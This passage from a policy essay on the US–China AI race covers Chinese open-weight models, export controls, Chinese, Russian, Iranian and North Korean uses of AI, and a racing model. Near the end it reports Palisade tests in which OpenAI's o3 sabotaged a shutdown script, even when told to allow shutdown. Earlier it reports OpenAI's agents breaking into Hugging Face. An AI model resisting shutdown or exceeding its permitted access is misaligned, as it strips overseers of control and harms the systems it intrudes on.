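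Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to it, but Americans still download its models. The department considered listing other Chinese laboratories in 2025, which would probably have had the same limited effect on users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, which do not include files that a Chinese company has already published.

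The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder step, requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped that publicity would discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing. President Trump had reason to avoid a quarrel that week because he was meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The chairmen published their report hours after he returned.

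### Restrict, replace or leave alone

Supporters of tougher action include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies it found guilty of stealing through distillation. Raleigh (2026) warns of dependence, censorship and Chinese leverage over the West in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, since cheap Chinese models compete with theirs. In August, days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

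However, a ban on American use would do little to prevent hacking. The chairmen's own example is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American companies such as DoorDash from using DeepSeek would not have prevented those break-ins.

The chairmen propose narrower measures, which would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen. Their 12 recommendations include a bar on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure, with a limited waiver. They also want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Both would help any buyer who wants to avoid a particular supplier, and the bar could hardly work without them, as Composer 2 shows.

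Their other main proposal is to build American alternatives. They asked Trump to give developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to have agencies use the resulting models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Nvidia had organised an industry letter supporting open-weight models in July. It publishes its own Nemotron models, but its larger interest is in selling the chips people need to run any open model. Meta and the start-ups Reflection AI and Thinking Machines also publish weights and would benefit from public support.

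An American open model would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because a foreign hacker could download it as easily as a Chinese model. Officials who worry mainly about hacking therefore have reason to oppose anyone publishing open models, while those who worry mainly about Chinese influence have reason to subsidise American ones.

Companies that already use Chinese models would mostly prefer the government to stay out of it, and they save money if it does. One of them, Thomson Reuters, says it has substantially retrained its version of Qwen and runs it entirely on its own systems. That protects its data from the developer, though Moolenaar argues that risks remain. American data-labelling companies also have an interest in the Chinese developers' success, because they reportedly earn about $500 million a year selling them training data.

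### Security arguments for openness

People who favour open models also appeal to security. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them investigate, but the safeguards on the leading American models blocked their requests, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

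Z.ai makes the same case for GLM-5.3. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. It has offered free scans to volunteers who maintain public software. Z.ai gains from presenting its product as a defensive tool, but the volunteers can check each reported flaw.

Reliability is another security argument for open-weight models. A hospital that used Fable 5 in June lost access overnight because of an American government order, but it would have kept a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. To a foreign government that fears dependence on Washington, the Chinese model may seem safer.

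These benefits and dangers come from the same abilities, so the balance depends on whether defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Small organisations with old software and few engineers are likely to be slow, even when the tool that finds the flaws is free.

### China's debate about openness

Chinese policy has its own tension between spreading AI abroad and keeping control of it. In a speech in July 2026, Xi supported openness but insisted on control.

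Some Chinese writers defend openness as protection against the United States. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reprints a Chinese translation of a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The report estimates that Chinese AI is 3 to 12 months behind and recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. In a critical introduction, the editors observe that the world's reliance on American software and payment systems lets Washington use them as weapons, as it did by restricting Russia's access after the invasion of Ukraine. They think the spread of Chinese AI could break the American monopoly. Moolenaar and Garbarino fear dependence on China for much the same reason.

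Releasing model weights openly becomes less attractive as models grow more dangerous. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model, and admitted that it could not control how people used the model after release. It then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. A two-week delay gives testers time to find some flaws in a model's safeguards, but is too short for developers to fix vulnerable software worldwide.

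Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Restrictions would keep hacking tools from foreign attackers and make it harder for American developers to learn from Chinese work. Chinese companies would also lose some of the foreign users they gained by publishing their models, and the restrictions would be the best evidence so far for the chairmen's warning about dependence. Older models would stay in circulation either way.

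## What China, Russia and Iran do with AI

American officials who speak of "our adversaries" in AI usually mean China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Of the four, only China trains models near the frontier. Its government mostly wants factories, schools and offices to use AI, while its army wants AI that could offset American strengths. Russia puts AI into drones. Iran has little AI of its own but has attacked data centres that run other countries' AI, and North Korea mainly steals money.

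### China's civilian plans

The State Council (2025) issued the main instructions for the AI+ Initiative in August 2025, telling every ministry and province to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so ordinary consumer purchases could bring China much closer to these targets without any improvement in AI models. The instructions mention national security in a single clause, in a passage about workplace accidents and disaster relief.

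China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-rated language models that month. Most of the plan's AI chapters, like the AI+ instructions, concern practical uses such as forecasting wind power, breeding crops and helping rural doctors with diagnoses.

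The plan mentions AGI, unlike the AI+ instructions. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) identifies it as the first major national policy document to do so. In Euclera's English translation, planners promise to encourage several kinds of AI research "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". They also propose a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" in a box on brain science. The two passages amount to a few words in more than 170 pages. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Transformer considers it less loaded than the English term.

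A government with a secret AGI project would not announce it in a five-year plan, so the wording alone is weak evidence of whether China has one. The plan also includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and a national system to monitor and schedule computing power. Beijing could later use both to concentrate its chips on one project, though their stated purpose is to provide ordinary users with cheap computing power.

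Some readers find the plan far more aggressive. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields. In Euclera's translation, those measures apply to chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The next section covers AI research in calmer language. The emergency wording therefore applies mainly to things that foreign suppliers could refuse to sell. This is also a securitizing move, but the threat it presents is dependence on foreign suppliers rather than a rival's more capable AI model.

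China is still competing. Its planners want to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", and GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* treats this emphasis on adoption as a warning to the United States and Europe. The strategy suits China because it has many factories and plenty of industrial data but a shortage of the best chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will get them there. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

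### What the Chinese army buys

Chinese military doctrine describes modernization in three stages. Mechanization gave the army machines, informatization gives it networks and data, and "intelligentization" means using AI to analyse the data, decide faster and strike more precisely. Xi Jinping has made intelligentization a top priority. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the army sees it as essential to matching or surpassing American forces by mid-century. The five-year plan calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter those of an opponent.

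The best public evidence of what this means in practice comes from the army's own shopping lists. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, or about 12 a day. The army asked for, among other things:

- software that predicts unrest and international crises from news and social media;
- better ways to detect American ships and submarines;
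- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles;
- tools to make deepfakes and to detect them.

Most of the projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. The army seems to be trying many things cheaply to see which work. It also hopes decision-support systems will make up for officers whose judgement it does not trust. However, the collection excludes secret purchases, and a request does not show that the army ever got a usable product.

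A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 contracts the army awarded in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties made up 11 of the 15 largest winners. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and most of those were founded after 2010. Civil–military fusion is meant to produce this result, but the study could not determine whether the policy caused it. The vast majority of these firms are not under American sanctions, and a ban on the well-known state manufacturers would not cover them.

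In a sample from 2020, CSET found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records, about half a per cent. The later study used different records, so comparing the two counts does not give a growth rate.

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, as summarised by DefenseScoop (2025), lists Chinese investment in drones, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and "information campaigns". Most of that list also applies to the American armed forces. But the Chinese army's requests show a specific interest in American strengths at sea and in space, which is some evidence that China is arming in response to the United States. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond with deception and better protection against Chinese sensors. If it does, the Chinese army will have a reason to ask for better sensors, as in any security dilemma.

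The study also supports the case for chip controls, because some requests specified Nvidia or AMD chips and others asked for models from DeepSeek, which trained on American hardware. The public evidence for a military rivalry is much stronger than the evidence that Beijing is rushing to build AGI.

### How Beijing talks about security

Chinese officials use the language of security at least as much as American ones, but they usually pair it with the language of growth. A 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) traces this formula to a 2014 declaration by Xi. Xi accepts that the two can conflict but insists on having both.

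Chinese officials have also broadened what they mean by AI "security". In the 2010s, according to Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), "controllable" AI meant that the state should control the technology. Since the early 2020s it has also meant that people should not lose control of it. Xi's speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 covered both concerns and ended with a call to "forestall loss of control". Nine days earlier he had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a harsher tone than before, according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

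In Shanghai, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He did not name the United States, but Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, took this as a criticism of American limits on sharing technology. In a 2023 initiative, China had similarly accused unnamed countries of forming exclusive groups to keep others from developing AI. The complaint has some basis, because American controls cover a great deal of civilian computing. But Beijing stretches the concept too. Its five-year plan lists grain silos and coal-to-gas plants as security projects, and Chinese regulators treat what a chatbot tells users about politics as a security matter.

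Xi presents cooperation, with China as a generous partner, as the alternative to an American-led race. He promised developing countries, which have most of the world's population, 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, or about 1,000 a year. He also announced AI centres run with regional groups and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan suspects that China will deliver less than it did on earlier schemes, because the state has less money. Although Xi never calls it a race, these offers compete with the American plan to export chips and models to the same countries.

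### Russia

Vladimir Putin made the most quoted remark about the AI race on 1 September 2017, the first day of the school year, in a televised lesson about careers and science. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he told students in Yaroslavl. He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. People who quote him as proof of a race usually leave that out. The promise may have been empty, but he was encouraging teenagers rather than announcing a programme, and Russia had no national AI strategy until October 2019.

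Russia has not come close to leading in AI since. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex make Russian-language chatbots. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many engineers left the country, and Western sanctions cut off the supply of advanced chips. T-Bank, another large Russian bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. Like Airbnb, it relies on a Chinese model, but it has fewer alternatives.

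Alex Karp of Palantir has claimed that "it's either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". It is imaginable that China could own AI, but Russia would have to rent it from someone else.

Russia is a serious competitor in battlefield AI. Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy can jam. According to Späth, Ukraine's newer drones carry a camera and a small computer that can lock onto a target and follow it after the link fails. Russia is working on the same problem. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. Ukraine has an interest in stressing both the danger and Russia's access to Western parts, but its engineers were able to examine recovered drones.

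A frontier model would be of little use in these drones. The software has to recognise a tank from a moving camera, on a chip far below the performance threshold for AI export controls. Separate sanctions forbid selling such chips to Russia, but Russia still gets them. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by trailing a long fibre-optic cable behind the drone.

### Iran's plans, hackers and propaganda

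Iran adopted a national AI plan in 2024 that aims to make it one of the world's ten leading countries in AI. That August its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, warned that powerful states would create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI and forbid others to go beyond a certain level. He was using Iran's nuclear history to argue for self-reliance. The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which shut every foreigner out of two American models, would have confirmed his suspicions, although it came from one government rather than an international agency.

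Iran has little equipment to carry out the plan. American sanctions ban nearly all trade with Iran, and the leading American AI companies do not offer their services there. In March 2025 officials presented the prototype of a national AI platform that relied on open-source software, partly so that it would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection.

Iranian groups have used American models all the same, through accounts that hide where they are:

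- In August 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to write articles and posts about the American presidential election. Most of the posts got few or no likes or shares.
- Two months later it reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government links to the Revolutionary Guards and blames for attacks on water systems, had asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment. OpenAI thought the answers gave the group little that it could not have found elsewhere.
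- Google reported in January 2025 that Iranians accounted for three-quarters of the use of its Gemini model by foreign influence operations. They mainly wrote, translated and adapted text.

The companies were describing their own products and could see only the accounts they caught. The reports also predate the much stronger hacking models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same groups could do now with an open-weight model.

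### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran has also used drones against the kind of computing infrastructure that AI relies on. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud computing sites in the Gulf. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports Amazon's statement that two of its data centres in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

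Amazon groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into at least three zones, so that a fire in one leaves the others running. All the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, a distance that protects against a flood but not an air raid. The drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banks, payment services and delivery apps across the Gulf failed, in some cases for more than a day. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cites a Reuters report of a second disruption in Bahrain later that month.

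Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military does run some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including some uses of Claude. Amazon would not comment on the claim, and as Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, no outsider has established whether the strikes interrupted any military computing. The confirmed harm was to people trying to make payments.

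Around the start of April, channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Microsoft, Nvidia and the Emirati firm G42, according to The Express Tribune (2026). On 3 April an Iranian general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre project in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI and G42. He threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology sites in the region with American shareholders if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iran's power plants (quoted in eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*).

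Data centres are large, fixed buildings, and an attacker can shut one down by hitting the cooling equipment outside. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, suggested that companies building them in the Gulf might need missile defences. In July Washington nevertheless made it easier to send advanced chips to the UAE, partly as a reward for helping against Iran, which put more chips within range of Iranian drones.

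### North Korea

North Korea has no known frontier model and no visible plan to build one. It uses hacking and remote job fraud to raise money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, one of the largest thefts in history. That August, Anthropic reported that North Koreans with false identities had used Claude to get remote programming jobs at large American companies and then to do the work. Their wages help pay for the country's weapons. Some of these workers could barely write code or professional English without the model, so AI removed a limit on how many people the government could place in such jobs.

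### Four governments, one phrase

| State | Frontier models | Use of AI | How it mainly threatens the United States or Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Competes, usually some months behind | Competes in industry and in its army | Growing military power, hacking and control of supplies |
| Russia | Does not compete | Competes in battlefield drones | Conventional and nuclear forces, hacking |
| Iran | Does not compete | Limited, mostly hacking and propaganda | Missiles, drones and allied armed groups |
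| North Korea | Does not compete | Fraud and hacking | Nuclear weapons, theft |

The phrase "our adversaries" can make the AI race look both closer and more violent than it is with any one country, because it combines China's laboratories with Iran's intentions. The technical competition comes from China, and the recent attacks on American companies came from Iran.

Each threat needs a different response. Denying H200 chips to China may slow its developers, but it would not stop a drone attack on a data centre in Bahrain. Air defences might stop the drone, but a better American model would not. Companies can make it harder for North Koreans to get hired by checking applicants' identities. Israel's main enemies, Iran and its allies, are not competing to build the most advanced AI models.

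The four governments help one another, which is the best reason to consider them together. Russia builds its Geran attack drones from an Iranian design, and progress by Chinese AI developers can reach Moscow or Tehran within days. However, that progress arrives as open-weight models, which are available on the same terms to everyone else, including American companies such as Airbnb.

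## Whether the case for racing holds up

People who want the United States to race rarely set out their whole argument. It has four premises:

1. A lead in AI can become decisive, so that the leader could impose its will on everyone else.
2. The rival, which nearly always means China, is seeking the same lead.
3. If the United States slows down, China will take the lead.
4. The two countries could not agree to slow down together, or could not check that both were doing so.

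The case for going as fast as possible is strong if a lead in AI can become decisive, China is seeking such a lead, a short delay would lose the United States its lead, and no agreement is possible. If a lead cannot become decisive, the country that comes second loses money and influence but not its independence. If China is not seeking a decisive lead, the United States is mostly racing against itself. If a short delay would not lose the lead, or an agreement is possible, the United States can be more careful.

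### Whether a lead can become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both think the United States and its allies can gain a large lead in AI over their adversaries. Amodei's "entente" depends on such a lead, because authoritarian states would have little reason to accept his terms unless the allies' advantage was overwhelming. In May 2026, his company, Anthropic, urged American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" and estimated that tighter chip controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

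Arbel and Tokson reply that military technology has always spread to other countries able to build it. They see only three ways to win such a race permanently: conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and then monitor it, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. They think officials who intend one of these should tell the public, since few people would understand "winning the race" to mean that.

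China also has nuclear weapons, which a country leading in AI would have to neutralise before it could dictate terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects analysts' suggestions for how advanced AI might do this, such as by finding the other side's submarines and mobile launchers or designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) had devised them. Arbel and Tokson also point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to any network, so hackers could not easily reach them.

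Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union still became its equal despite that four-year monopoly, which weakens the case that a lead of one or two years would settle matters. Ferguson notes that American leaders showed striking restraint at the time. A lead may therefore be decisive only for a government willing to use it brutally.

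Paul Scharre's view of military AI as a contest over adoption also counts against the premise. He told Rodriguez that armies have usually gained more from learning to use a technology, such as tanks, than from having it first. But the comparison may not hold, because AI, unlike tanks, might design better versions of itself.

### Self-improving AI

AI systems already do much of the programming needed to build new ones. If they took over the rest of the research, each generation could build a better successor faster than people could, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. That possibility is the best reply to the claim that the race has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson accept that an intelligence explosion is one possible route to a lasting lead, but only if the gains are exponential.

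A simple example shows why the kind of growth matters. Suppose the leader's AI starts to improve itself six months before the rival's does.

- **Steady gains:** If each AI gains 10 points a month, the leader has 120 points after a year and the rival has 60. After five years the scores are 600 and 540, so the leader has gone from twice as good to 11 per cent better.
- **Doubling:** If each AI doubles in ability every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable as the rival's, and it stays 64 times as capable for as long as the doubling continues.

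Even if capability keeps doubling, the rival reaches any given level six months after the leader. If the rival needs only a fixed ability to be safe, such as a reliable defence of its power grid, the leader has six months to exploit the difference. But if the outcome depends on the two sides' relative strength, the leader keeps its advantage.

Arbel and Tokson expect growth to slow down, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and software that improves itself still needs chips, factories and electricity. Many AI researchers expect a dramatic speedup instead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents were predicting something nobody has seen. But even a temporary burst of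 growth would be decisive if it lasted until the leader did something its rival could not undo.

The first premise is therefore plausible if AI starts to improve itself quickly, and weak otherwise. But if a lead would be decisive, the side that is behind has a reason to act before it loses.

Ferguson thinks this danger is close. In his view, Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack with a model like Mythos and decide to act first. Taiwan is the obvious target because of its chip factories. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over that.

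Rendall and colleagues are less certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over some data centres. They think the risk of an attack would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Such an observation would be the best evidence for the first premise, but it would also make the race most dangerous.

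### Whether China seeks the same lead

Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) starts from China's general ambitions. They argue that China wants a different world order than the United States does, that AI gives a state more power to shape that order, and that China is already building up its forces and planning to invade Taiwan. A government with those aims would want to lead in any important technology.

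This is a good reason to expect China to want strong AI, particularly for its army, but it is not evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. China's published plans are mostly about using AI in industry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington's June order on Anthropic's models and Beijing's reported interest in restricting foreign access to Chinese ones may be early steps toward such measures.

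They also doubt that the American government has acted as though it were in such a race, since it allowed Nvidia to sell almost 900,000 H200 chips to China. Officials who believed the next two years would decide who rules the world would probably not approve that sale.

### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

Some critics think talk of a race could create one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued as early as 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that the rhetoric was itself dangerous because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and governments to prepare for conflict, even if nobody had been racing before. Arbel and Tokson use "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires.

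If American officials announce that the country is in a race and spend accordingly, Chinese officials who favour caution could lose the argument at home, and China could speed up. The Americans could then point to China's progress as proof that they were right.

There is a little evidence that this is happening. The conference participant in Shanghai who complained about the Action Plan's first sentence described the second step. Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated AI's contribution to the American campaign against Iran but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. He also cites a recent article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that calls for more research into the risks of new technologies and "special protection of national strategic assets", though a security minister might call for such measures in any year. Ferguson considers Beijing's fear rational.

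The objection that talk of a race creates one is hard to test, because nobody can observe how China would have acted without such talk from Americans. China also set itself the goal of world leadership in AI in 2017, before most American officials were talking about a race. Even if American talk did create the race, the race is now real. Anyone who accepts the objection has a good reason to speak differently, but still needs a separate argument that slowing down is safe.

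### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can use that lead to make AI safer. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. American developers could "cash in" some of the lead by taking time for extra safety work when AI begins to improve itself, and Washington could use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

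On this account, whether a delay gives up the lead depends on how long it lasts. Government testers put the best Chinese open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind on most measures. With a six-month lead, the United States could spend three months on safety and still be ahead. The 30-day review in Trump's June order would use up at most about a sixth of that lead, and only if every developer stopped all other work during the review, which they would not.

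The harder problem is persuading anyone to give up any of the lead. An official who believes that any month could be decisive will always want to keep one more in reserve. In a 2025 strategy paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned about this. They recalled the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", and feared that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang raised this concern even though both had urged the United States to beat China in AI.

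The lead also belongs to companies rather than to the country. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it well before a Chinese developer did. The United States can therefore use its lead to slow down safely only if a rule binds all its leading developers. In American politics, people mostly cite the race with China as a reason to oppose such rules.

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that faster American development also speeds up China's. OpenAI said little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review of nuclear lessons, drew a similar conclusion from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He expects the main ideas to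 leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, which would leave the leader very little time for safety work at the end. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's plan to secure that time with a large lead is unreliable, and developers should do the safety work earlier.

Some technologies reach rivals much more slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson accept these exceptions and suggest that an American advantage in chips and power generation would last longer than one in models. Those advantages don't depend on releasing a model a month earlier or testing it less.

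### A model of two racing teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the trade-off between speed and safety mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the simplest version, two teams each try to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a certain ability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*. The team with the higher score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and the rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks the rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

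Suppose both teams know that one of them is ahead by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it has to think about what the other team will do. The follower has two options:

- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*. On average it gets *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Cut safety and overtake.** To win, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It then gets about *s* − *d*.

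The follower is content to lose as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*. If its lead is at least *e*, it can choose complete safety.

| Lead (*d*) | Hostility (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

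This calculation partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a larger lead does make the leader safer. But halving the follower's hostility helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. The leader's own opinion of its rival doesn't matter, because the leader is going to win anyway and only needs to know how careful it can be and still win. If the United States is ahead, the hostility that matters is how bad the Chinese government thinks an American victory would be.

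A policy can therefore extend the lead and still increase the danger. Suppose Washington raises its lead from 0.1 to 0.15 in a way that also raises China's hostility from 0.5 to 1. The safety level falls from 0.2 to 0.15, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 to 85 per cent. The offer to share benefits in Amodei's entente should make an American victory look less bad to Beijing, but the military threat should make it look worse.

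### What the model leaves out

The model is useful mainly for showing which changes help and which hurt. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a lead or a government's hostility on the scales it uses.

It also assumes the first premise, that there is one prize and the team that comes second has no say in what happens. If the second team could still build something valuable and defend itself, both teams would have less reason to take risks.

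In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, some safety work improves the product, since customers prefer AI that does what they ask. But making safety work less of a drag on speed does not always reduce danger. Hatz describes another model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. In that model, too, closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, which is worrying because American and Chinese AI systems are months apart.

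The teams in the model choose only once and cannot talk, whereas real developers watch one another for years, and governments can make rules, offer concessions or punish cheating. In the model, ideas also do not leak between teams, so the leader's progress never helps the follower.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger generally grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, which complicates the case for openness between rivals. Inspectors who revealed only that the two sides were nearly equal in ability could make both more reckless, but evidence that each side was being careful might reassure the other.

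### Whether the rivals could agree

Dodge and Hochberg expect any agreement on AI to fail. They argue that China would sign because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and that it would then cheat. They also expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would protect Chinese companies. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

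They also think nobody could check compliance, because a model can switch from civilian to hostile work with no visible change. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing and skilled people, and move "as quickly as possible" themselves.

That alternative also depends on checking. Dodge and Hochberg describe how China gets access to restricted chips through Singapore and rented servers. If officials can learn to track chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could use some of the same methods to enforce a treaty. But a treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese data centres, whereas the United States can enforce a ban at a few factories in friendly countries. Both the ban and the treaty would become harder to enforce if, as Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms eventually let developers build superintelligence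 on widely available hardware.

Some of Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence is also a reason to hesitate. In tests by Palisade Research in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg take such results as a sign of how important it is to control the spread of the technology, but keeping chips from China would not make an American model obey an order to shut down.

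Ferguson shares much of their view of the rivalry, which he calls a second Cold War, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with their weapons. He argues that China has a reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable.

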